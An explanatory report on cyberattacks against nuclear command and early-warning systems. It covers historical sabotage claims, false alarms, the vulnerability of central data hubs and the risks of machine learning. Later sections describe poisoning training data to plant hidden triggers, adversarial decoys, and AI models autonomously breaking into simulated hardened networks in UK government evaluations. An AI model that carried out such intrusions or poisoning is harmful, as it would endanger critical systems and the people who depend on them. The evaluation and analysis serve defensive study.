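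These are strong arguments against the idea of someone taking over a missile seconds before launch. Michael Sulmeyer, then a cyber expert at Harvard, also rejected that idea in Axios' *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile*, but he found a long series of quieter steps more consistent with the reporting. The arguments are weaker against the campaign as the Times described it, which included electronic attack as well as hacking. President George W. Bush had also accelerated an older programme to slip defective parts into North Korea's supply chain. A bad valve can destroy a missile that has no computer in it, which would be left-of-launch sabotage but perhaps not a cyber operation.

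Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, told the BBC there was a "very strong belief" that US cyber methods had made several North Korean missile tests fail, according to CNN's *Could the US take out North Korea's missiles before launch?* (2017). He chaired Parliament's intelligence committee until 2015, so he may have heard more than most, but he offered no evidence. Joseph Bermudez, an analyst interviewed for The Hill's *US unlikely to have been behind botched North Korean missile launch*, thought a rushed programme with few resources was the more likely cause of the failures.

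Supporters of the campaign told the Times that it had delayed a North Korean threat to American cities by several years. North Korea may have had to give up on the Musudan and find a better engine, and sabotage may have contributed to that. But North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, four months after the story appeared, so any delay was nearly over by the time the story was published.

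### Sabotage at the factory

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of a cyber operation that damaged a nuclear programme. The worm infected the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz and drove its centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, at harmful speeds while operators saw normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010 and published detailed studies of the code. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally accepted responsibility.

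The worm's effect is still disputed. Lin and Zegart write that it is widely credited with slowing Iran's progress towards a nuclear weapon. Lewis considers it little more than an annoyance that delayed enrichment by a few months, since Iran went on to install thousands more centrifuges. The Times reported that it was effective for several years until Iran understood what was happening. These accounts are partly compatible, because a worm can break machines for years without delaying the whole programme by nearly as long.

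Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Natanz was a factory, not part of a command network. A saboteur has time to study a plant that stays in one place and runs every day, and can try again after a failure, whereas a launch-control system may matter for only a few minutes and may have changed since the attacker last saw it. Lin and Zegart stress that a small change in a target's configuration can make a cyber weapon useless, while a torpedo with a big enough warhead will damage a ship whether it is made of wood or steel. Stuxnet shows that an attacker can reach equipment cut off from the internet and deceive the people watching it, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone could do so at a chosen moment during a crisis.

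Iran's missiles may also have been a target. *Missile Sabotage by Covert Means* (Lin, 2019) summarises a February 2019 report by Sanger and Broad that the Trump administration had accelerated a secret programme to put faulty parts and materials into Iran's aerospace supply chains. Lin had written a book chapter on how a state might hack a missile development programme, but called it informed speculation and did not link it to any real operation. Two years earlier, Lewis had cited Iran as a reason to doubt the story that North Korea's missile programme had been hacked. He argued that the two countries worked so closely on missiles that anyone who hacked one programme would probably have hacked the other, yet Iran's missiles were not failing in flight.

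### Launchers and air defences in Iran

The closest any known cyber operation has come to attacking missiles ready for use was in June 2019, after Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. Two officials told Tami Abdollah of the Associated Press that US Cyber Command had disabled computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guards used to control rocket and missile launchers. A third official confirmed the outline of the operation. Planners had worked on it for weeks, and President Trump approved it.

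The Council on Foreign Relations' *Attack on Iranian computer systems* (2019) records that Iranian officials called the attack unsuccessful. Iran's communications minister, Mohammad Javad Jahromi, said in a statement quoted by Kayhan Life that the country's firewalls had stopped 33 million attacks in the previous year. Almost all of those must have been routine attempts, and the figure gives no information about the Guards' launch computers. The American account is more specific, but nobody has published evidence for it either. Iran is not known to have tried to fire the missiles during the operation, so the American claim is about disabled computers, not a failed launch.

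Six years later, Israel attacked Iranian launchers on a much larger scale and mainly by physical means. The Israeli military filmed its air strikes, and The Washington Times also reported sabotage inside Iran. Citing an Israeli think tank, the newspaper added that missile technicians had been "neutralised" in the days before the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites. All of these were left-of-launch operations. Iran still fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the twelve-day war, so the strikes reduced the attack but did not prevent it.

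The United States used cyber weapons in the same war, but against air defences. According to several US officials quoted in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*, Cyber Command attacked a military system connected to the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, which helped prevent Iran from launching surface-to-air missiles at American aircraft. It is the best public case of a cyber operation that kept missiles from being fired. However, these were short-range defensive missiles, and the attackers chose when the raid took place, whereas someone trying to stop a nuclear launch would have to act when the other side decided to launch.

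On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a larger bombing campaign against Iran, and this time the US military spoke openly about Cyber Command's role. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named Cyber Command and Space Command as the "first movers", according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among 'First Movers' in Strikes Against Iran* reports that he said they had weakened Iran's ability "to see, communicate, and respond". It also lists ballistic missile sites and command centres among the physical targets.

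Caine's statement documents the operation, but its effect is harder to establish. CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* notes that Iran's internet traffic fell to 4% of its normal level. The Iranian government, rather than hackers, appears to have imposed most of the shutdown, and bombs may have cut some of the cables. Failures in Iran's military networks are also hard to attribute, because a radar post can go silent after a cyber operation, jamming or a missile strike. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, written soon after the strikes began, relied on Caine's briefing for what Cyber Command had done and left open whether cyber operations are useful mainly in the opening attack.

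### China's National Time Service Center

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a three-year campaign to break into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre supplies precise time to China's armed forces, banks, power grids and transport networks, and has links to the BeiDou satellite navigation system. The NSA did not comment.

Unnamed defence analysts cited by The Washington Times saw the accusation as a clue to America's secret left-of-launch work. In theory, an intruder who corrupted the time signal could give Chinese missiles false navigation data. The newspaper also suggested, without naming a source, that artificial intelligence could help turn Chinese missiles against Beijing.

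The break-in is plausible, since such an important centre is an obvious target for the NSA, but the public has only a rival government's accusation to go on. The idea that it was meant for left-of-launch attacks is a further guess. Someone with access to the centre could use it to spy, or to prepare to disrupt China's economy in a war. Long-range ballistic missiles also steer mainly by onboard instruments, so a false time signal would probably do more harm to China's conventional precision weapons than to its nuclear ones.

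### Known weaknesses in US networks

Official reviews have found serious weaknesses in American military systems but have not shown that an enemy used them against nuclear forces. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published the best-known review, *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, in January 2013. The report concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated and well-resourced opponent. Pentagon test teams had regularly defeated military systems with tools anyone could download from the internet.

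The board's main finding on nuclear forces was that the military regularly tested its nuclear systems for reliability but had not assessed most of them from end to end against the most capable kind of cyber attacker. An Air Force study in 2007 had covered only part of the problem for land-based missiles. The board urged the Pentagon to make sure that nuclear command and the weapons themselves would survive a cyber attack by such an adversary. According to the Times, the board warned in a later report, from early 2017, that the United States must never let North Korea "hold vital U.S. strike systems at risk".

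Later audits found that basic problems persisted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that testers had found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. The office did not name the systems, so the finding cannot be applied directly to NC3. In December 2018, the Pentagon's inspector general reported on five sites that held technical information about missile defence. Some had failed to enforce two-step logins or encrypt data, and one had not fixed a flaw first identified in 1990.

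The nearest thing to a known intrusion into American warning networks became public in November 2026. *Hackers Breach Cloud Host of North America's air-defense radar feeds* (Shalev, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that the Air Force had found hackers inside Cloud One, its main cloud computing system. Cloud One hosts one program that carries air-defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations. Reuters could not determine who the hackers were or whether they had stolen anything.

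Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) reported that the breach did not affect any classified or mission-critical system. Someone who breaks into a cloud cannot necessarily reach every program hosted on it. Air-defence radars also look mainly for aircraft and cruise missiles, not ballistic missiles. If the first accounts are right, the hackers at most entered a cloud that nuclear-warning systems share with many other users. The investigation was still under way at the end of November, and first accounts of a breach often change.

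### How secrecy distorts the record

Secrecy hides some successful operations. An attacker who has found a way into a missile factory or command network has good reason to keep quiet, because the owner would close the opening once it became known. The victim may not know about the attack, or may not want to admit it. Schilling expected anyone who had sabotaged North Korea's missiles to "wait decades" for public credit. According to Lin and Zegart, Michael Hayden, who led both the NSA and the CIA, recalled that even the phrase "offensive cyber operations" was classified in the early 2000s. Defenders are secretive too. The Pentagon does not publish the yearly assessments of NC3 that Congress requires, and the Air Force refused to discuss the security of particular networks when Reuters asked about Cloud One.

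But secrecy also allows people to claim successes that nobody can check. The Times noted that a victory over North Korea's missiles, "real or imagined", could be used to argue for spending more on cyber weapons. Schiller and Hayes wondered whether officials had leaked the story to win a policy debate in Washington or to start a hunt for traitors in Pyongyang. If they wanted to start a hunt for traitors, it may have worked whether or not anyone had interfered with a missile. In late 2016, Kim Jong Un reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage. Accusers have motives too, and China's ministry had an obvious interest in presenting the United States as the aggressor.

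In 2026 the US government became more willing to claim such operations publicly. Lawfare describes President Trump taking credit for a power cut in Caracas during the American operation in Venezuela, and treats Caine's briefing on Iran as part of the same change. More operations will probably become public as a result, though governments have much less reason to announce failed ones.

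## How could intruders blind or deceive an early-warning system?

Intruders could try to blind an early-warning system to a real attack, or make it report a false one, by interfering with its sensors, the links that carry their data, or the centres that combine the data into a single report.

### Many sensors, few hubs

Most writing on the subject concentrates on what hackers can do and how leaders might react. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that this neglects the shape of the network. Each sensor, computer or command post is a node, and a node with many connections is a hub. A network with many small nodes and several routes between them, such as the internet, keeps working after many random losses, but one that depends on a few large hubs can collapse after losing one or two. States build hubs because a centralised network is faster, cheaper and easier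 to control.

For most of the nuclear age, US warning of a missile attack depended on a few satellites, so losing even one or two would have left a dangerous gap. The United States now has far more sensors, many of which serve both conventional and nuclear missions. The sensors send their data to a few large processing centres, where software merges it. In Schneider's view, this has moved the weak point from the sensors to the processing centres.

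An attacker who wanted to disable many different sensors would need a separate way into each type and a separate exploit. Suppose four types of sensor watch the same launch area, and an attacker has a 20% chance of breaking each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of breaking all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four report through one centre that is just as hard to break, the chance of silencing them rises to 20%, because the attacker only has to break the centre.

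Having many sensors protects a network less if only one of them covers a particular place, or if a state buys them in bulk from one vendor and they all share a flaw. Russia, with perhaps four working warning satellites, is still close to the position the United States used to be in. The planned US fleet of missile-tracking satellites will be much larger, but one exploit could disable a hundred identical satellites.

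Intruders could in principle disable a processing centre, for example by cutting its power or cooling. Schneider expects most centres to have generators or manual substitutes, so the interruption would be short and would mainly help an attacker who was about to strike. Interfering with data entering or leaving a centre generally requires physical access or a position close to the link. Cables on home soil are the hardest to reach, and undersea cables are easier. Satellite ground stations are stationary, so their links are easier to jam than those of a moving aircraft.

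Schneider considers altered data more dangerous than lost data, mainly because it undermines trust. Operators who discover that some of their data is false have to wonder about the rest, so even a small manipulation might lead them to distrust the whole system. Schneider infers this from network theory and public descriptions of US networks, and there is no known case of it happening.

### Ways in, and why they are hard to use

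Spoofing, or feeding a system false signals or messages that it accepts as real, is older than hacking. In the early 1960s the United States spoofed Soviet air-defence radars in Cuba to test the equipment and its operators, according to *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) describes a Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, which combined electronic warfare and information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. It also cites reports that Israel used a cyber operation to disable Syrian air defences during its 2007 raid on a nuclear site. However, the radars in Cuba and Syria were meant to detect aircraft and belonged to smaller networks than those that warn of nuclear attack.

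Unal and Lewis list 13 areas of nuclear weapons systems that might be open to cyberattack, many of them communication links or data stores. US missile warning relies on satellites, ground radars, intelligence centres and weather centres that help explain odd readings. Large radars steer their beams electronically, so an intruder in their computers might be able to manipulate them, while satellites are more exposed through the data they exchange with the ground. Unal and Lewis conclude that compromising some of these nodes would at least damage confidence in dual phenomenology, the cross-check between two kinds of sensor.

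An intruder might also get in through a supplier. Britain and the United States leave much of their nuclear weapons work to private companies, and hackers breached General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman in 2010 and Lockheed Martin in 2011. Software firms often leave a back door in their products so that they can repair them, and an intruder who finds it can use it too. Most countries buy computer chips on the world market, and someone could tamper with a chip before it reaches a military system. Even a country under sanctions has difficulty avoiding foreign parts. The debris of a rocket that North Korea launched in 2012 contained components from Britain, the United States and South Korea.

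Lindsay agrees that NC3 has many weaknesses but thinks it is extremely difficult to turn them into a working operation. An attacker must carry out a long reconnaissance, acquire expertise in systems that few outsiders have seen, and rehearse until commanders trust the plan. The attacker must also predict how crews will behave when their equipment goes wrong, since people who notice a fault will work around it. Once inside, the attacker needs to receive progress reports and send new instructions undetected. Almost every operation also needs tools made for its particular target.

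Lindsay expects the command network of a working nuclear force to be a harder target than the enrichment plant that Stuxnet attacked after years of preparation. He also expects that only other nuclear powers would attempt such an attack, because an attacker would want some protection if the operation failed or the victim discovered it. Defenders have some advantages, since they can closely monitor a limited number of valuable systems and install backups of different designs.

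These two accounts are compatible because Unal and Lewis list vulnerabilities, while Lindsay describes the work that remains after an intruder has found one. An intruder may have a doctored chip inside a radar for years but no way to choose when it acts or to learn whether a software update has made it useless. AI tools may have reduced some of this work since Lindsay wrote.

The difficulty also depends on the intruder's goal. To fake an attack convincingly, an intruder has to fool both satellites and radars, which requires nearly everything on Lindsay's list. An intruder who only wants the owner to doubt the system needs much less, because a single discovered intrusion might be enough.

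### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

No public case shows how officers would treat a false warning planted by an intruder. The closest evidence comes from accidents. In 1960, a new US warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported them as a missile attack. Officers soon recognised the mistake.

On 9 November 1979, a false warning of a large Soviet missile attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the Pentagon's war room and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* gives the same account. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with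 software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, without the president on board. William Odom, a military aide at the White House, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling President Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The account of the calls is Brzezinski's, as retold by the later defence secretary Robert Gates, and their date is disputed. The National Security Archive places them in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980.

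In a memorandum from the same autumn, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom argued against firing land-based missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack was under way.

In June 1980, a computer fault at NORAD twice caused false warnings of a missile attack. NORAD's computers constantly sent the command posts routine messages giving the number of approaching missiles, which was normally zero. On 3 June the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was running the computers to find its cause, and the bomber crews went on alert again.

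The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, but Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. The GAO, which audits for Congress, found deeper problems of poor management and inadequate computers in its 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. In 1985 testimony, the GAO recalled that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of fixing the chip, the test procedures and the test facilities at more than $16 million.

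In both years the sensors worked correctly. The false warnings came from the central computers that processed and passed on warning data, the kind of hub that worries Schneider. Officers discovered the mistakes by checking what the sensors had detected.

A sensor error caused the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a new system of infrared satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was a malfunction. By his own later account, he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

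These alarms, none of which was a hack, show how people have responded to warnings that turned out to be false. They took reversible steps, such as starting engines and launching command aircraft, and looked for confirmation before doing anything else. The Union of Concerned Scientists attributes some of the caution in 1979 to low tension between the two countries. Petrov's case suggests that people can be cautious even when tension is high, since Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

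Brown assured Carter that the people who read the data would prevent any irreversible action. But the political scientist Scott Sagan thought the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The record is also biased towards good outcomes, because researchers can study only false alarms that did not start a nuclear war.

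An intruder would also try to avoid the obvious errors that expose accidental false alarms. An experienced officer would find a missile count made up of repeated twos, or an attack with only five missiles, odd. An intruder who had studied the system could fake a believable number of missiles at a tense moment, and might try to interfere with the checks officers would make next.

Caution also has a drawback, because officers who have seen several false alarms may take longer to believe a real one. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

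### What is a joint alarm worth?

A simple calculation shows why dual phenomenology is so valuable, and how a corrupted hub can undo it. The numbers are invented. Suppose that in any given hour:

- each of two independent sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, or about once every six weeks;
- there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a real attack, or about once every 114 years;
- both sensors would certainly detect a real attack.

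The chance that both sensors raise a false alarm in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Over a million hours, the officers can expect one joint alarm from a real attack and one from coincidence, so when both sensors report an attack, the probability that it is real is about 50%. With only one sensor, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack, and the probability would be 0.1%.

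Now suppose both sensors report through the same hub, and each hour there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone or something corrupts the hub so that it shows both sensors reporting an attack. This would happen about once every 14 months, adding about 100 false joint alarms over a million hours. Only one of the resulting 102 joint alarms would be real, so the probability that a joint alarm is real falls to about 1%.

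NORAD had four false alerts in the seven months from November 1979 to June 1980, and at least three of them came from its central computers. This suggests that the rate of corruption is plausible, even if it looks high.

| Chance of a real attack in any hour | Alarm from one sensor | Alarm from both sensors | Alarm from both, through a hub that may be corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
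| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 50% |

The lower rows represent a crisis, when an attack is already more likely before any alarm sounds. Officers would be right to take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis, which is one reason a false warning is more dangerous then. The one-sensor column also matters if, as in Blair's timeline, a president hears the options before any radar has detected the missile.

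Adding sensors does not help if they all report through a hub that might be corrupted, because a single intrusion could falsify every report. A third independent sensor with the same error rate would raise the probability in the first row from 50% to 99.9% if the hub were sound, but the probability would stay at about 1% if the hub might be corrupted.

It works much better to bypass the hub by telephoning the radar station, where the crew can read their own screens. A corrupted hub can then cause a false joint alarm only if the radar also raises a false alarm in the same hour. The probability that a joint alarm signals a real attack goes back up to about 48%, nearly what it was with a trustworthy hub. Officers made this kind of check in 1979 and 1980. It works only if the telephone line and the radar's own display are free of interference.

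The same calculation applies to real warnings. Officers who see a joint alarm cannot tell at first whether it is the one real alarm or one of the 101 false ones, so they have to treat both the same way. If they suspect that someone has hacked the hub, they should trust all its alarms less, including the accurate ones. An intruder could therefore weaken a country's warning system without faking a missile, if the country found evidence of the intrusion but did not know how far it went.

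Finding an intruder could also make officers think that an attack is more likely, since a rival might break in just before striking. That would make an alarm more credible, while the suspicion of tampering would make it less credible. If the discovery raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, an alarm through the suspect hub would have a 50% chance of being real. But if it also raised the estimated chance of corruption from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, that figure would drop back to 1%. Officers would have to choose these estimates themselves, and in a real crisis they would have little time to argue about them.

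An alarm with even a 1% chance of being real makes an attack about 10,000 times as likely as it seemed an hour earlier. That could justify moving a president to safety, but it would be a terrible reason to fire nuclear weapons.

### What machine learning adds

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces automation in early warning back to the air-defence computers of the 1950s. By the 1970s, software was detecting missile plumes in satellite data. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the AI in missile-warning systems as rule-based. It follows set rules to identify a launch and a trajectory, and people then check the result. Nuclear planners have traditionally preferred software that always produces the same output from the same input, because they can inspect and test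 it.

A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples. That can make it better at recognising faint or complicated patterns, but it also gives an intruder more to attack. Hays lists tampered training data, deceptive inputs and opaque outputs among the risks.

Tampering with training data, or "poisoning", happens before the system goes into service. An intruder who altered enough of the examples could teach it to overlook a certain kind of launch, or to react to a harmless pattern as if it were a missile. The system might perform well in every ordinary test, because the flaw would appear only when the chosen pattern did. Early warning may be especially exposed because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers have to use missile tests, space launches and simulations. Mishra and Reiner note that military training data is scarce in general. Hays warns that a rival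 might also poison or manipulate the information that allies exchange.

An attacker can try to fool a system already in use by giving it misleading inputs. Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make image-recognition software misidentify it. Someone could in principle design a decoy or a signal that exploits a warning system's mistakes in the same way, without breaking into the network. But the attacker would need to know a good deal about a secret system, and would have to produce the misleading heat or radar reflection in the real world, where clouds and viewing angles change. Researchers have shown that such attacks work on civilian software, but how well they would work on a missile-warning system is unknown outside governments. Mishra and Reiner still list reliable resistance to such attacks among the unsolved technical problems.

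Opaque outputs make the other two problems harder to catch. In 1980 an officer could see "200" on one screen and nothing from the sensors on another. When a system merges all its data into one judgement, such as a 94% probability of attack, the reason for it may be in a form that nobody can check in a few minutes. Engineers can reduce the problem by displaying each sensor's reading beside the merged result. The data-merging designs in the Chinese technical papers mentioned earlier raise the same concern.

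Hays also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without questioning it. Time pressure makes this worse. As an example of what can happen when people act too quickly to deliberate, he cites the USS *Vincennes*, a US warship with a highly automated combat system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The comparison is imperfect, because the ship was in a gun battle at the time and its crew misread accurate data. Still, it is a useful contrast to Petrov's case because it shows that trained people don't always stop to doubt.

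### What the United States is adopting

The United States is bringing AI into the work that supports nuclear decisions, while promising that people will still make them. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not mention AI. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised that a human would remain "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The defence act for 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

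Some of this technology is already in use. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. NORAD previously kept much of this data in separate systems, so nobody could see it all together. Hays reports that the Space Force is exploring AI to tell real threats from space debris and solar reflections, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile paths from clutter.

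Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, set out similar aims at an intelligence conference in Tampa in August 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he wanted to merge data from space-based sensors and intelligence sources to detect threats better, and said that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them. He repeated that AI would not replace people in key decisions, and admitted that the military was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology. Correll also said that the targets of America's rivals include supply chains, sensors and communications. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports his warning that control of information may become as important as control of territory.

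Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He would accept AI for tasks such as monitoring equipment and predicting when it needs maintenance, but he considers automated threat assessment by opaque models high-risk when it drives a decision to launch on warning.

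Cotton's wording on keeping a human in the loop covers actions critical to "informing" the president, which ought to include assessing an attack. But software that filters and merges the data may already have determined what the officers see. A person who receives only the merged picture can approve or reject it but cannot check whether it is true. Hays therefore calls for systems that can explain their results, independent audits, and tests in which teams deliberately try to fool the systems.

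There is a good argument that merging data makes deception harder. If two sensors disagree, officers may not know which one to believe, but if 300 sensors watch the same region and only one reports a missile that the others should have detected, software can mark that report as suspect within seconds. Schneider agrees, and thinks it would be very difficult to change the overall picture by corrupting a few sensors. AI could also keep the warning picture usable after some sensors had failed.

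The protection depends on independent sensors and on sound software to compare them. Three hundred sensors that share a flawed component could all make the same mistake, and an intruder in the comparison software could hide a correct report by marking it as suspect. Schneider suggests either building duplicate hubs, which is safer but expensive, or defending a few hubs very well, which costs less but relies on the defenders always succeeding. Keeping a separate line from each main type of sensor to the officers who judge the warning would preserve the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, though it would give them more to do in the few minutes available.

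## How does AI change what intruders can do?

AI can make attacks on computer networks more frequent by making them cheaper and faster and by letting less skilled people attempt them. It can also make attacks more powerful by finding flaws that nobody knew about or completing longer chains of steps than most intruders could manage. A nuclear command network with no internet connection and alert operators may withstand any number of ordinary attacks, so powerful attacks are a greater threat to it than frequent ones.

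Lindsay thought nuclear networks were hard to attack because attackers needed reconnaissance, expertise and custom-made tools. In tests on simulated company networks, AI models now do much of this work. No public test has involved anything like a nuclear network.

### Tests on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests new AI models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model receives a goal and a connection to the network, and must plan and carry out an attack without human help.

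One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that these would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. Another range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs machinery.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps they completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 to 9.8. Increasing that budget tenfold improved results by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the operator. On the industrial range, the most recent models still averaged fewer than two of seven steps.

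Progress was much faster after that. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the corporate attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. On the industrial range, it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure there revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery. By May, a newer version of the model had completed the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

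| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (corporate, 32 steps) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial, 7 steps) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened corporate) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
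| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also tracks the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method, which uses shorter exercises that each test a narrow skill to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would nearly triple at the slower rate and grow nearly sixfold at the faster one.

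Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its exercises had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The human timings are also incomplete, since AISI has measured them for just over a third of the exercises and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Still, the research organisation METR used different tasks and found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

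These early ranges favored the attacker. AISI had built in a weak route for the models to find, and each run began with access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

### A hardened range falls

AISI spent five months building a harder test, called Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. The test simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate areas for business, administration and research, and its designers planted no attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the simulated company in every completed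 run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. The models knew their goal and little else. They formed hypotheses about how the network behaved, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Lindsay expected an attacker to need people with rare skills for this sort of work. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). One way for a model to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical"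 is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

Zero Energy was still easier than a well-defended network in some respects. It had automatic protection but no people watching for intruders, and AISI had turned off one of the usual Windows defences for technical reasons. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. The models had no passwords, but AISI treats them as attackers who already have a foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test breaking into the network separately from moving around inside it.

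The range was also harder because it had no cloud services and no real users, so the models could not trick an employee or find a forgotten account. AISI considers the results a lower bound and thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

Irregular, a commercial evaluator, reached a more cautious conclusion about the older of the two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The later AISI result does not necessarily contradict this, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the setup mistake gave the model a head start.

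Irregular's short exercises also showed that OpenAI's models had become much better at breaking in but not noticeably better at hiding, which matters for closely watched networks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evading detection, up from 51%.

### More attacks, mostly of familiar kinds

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

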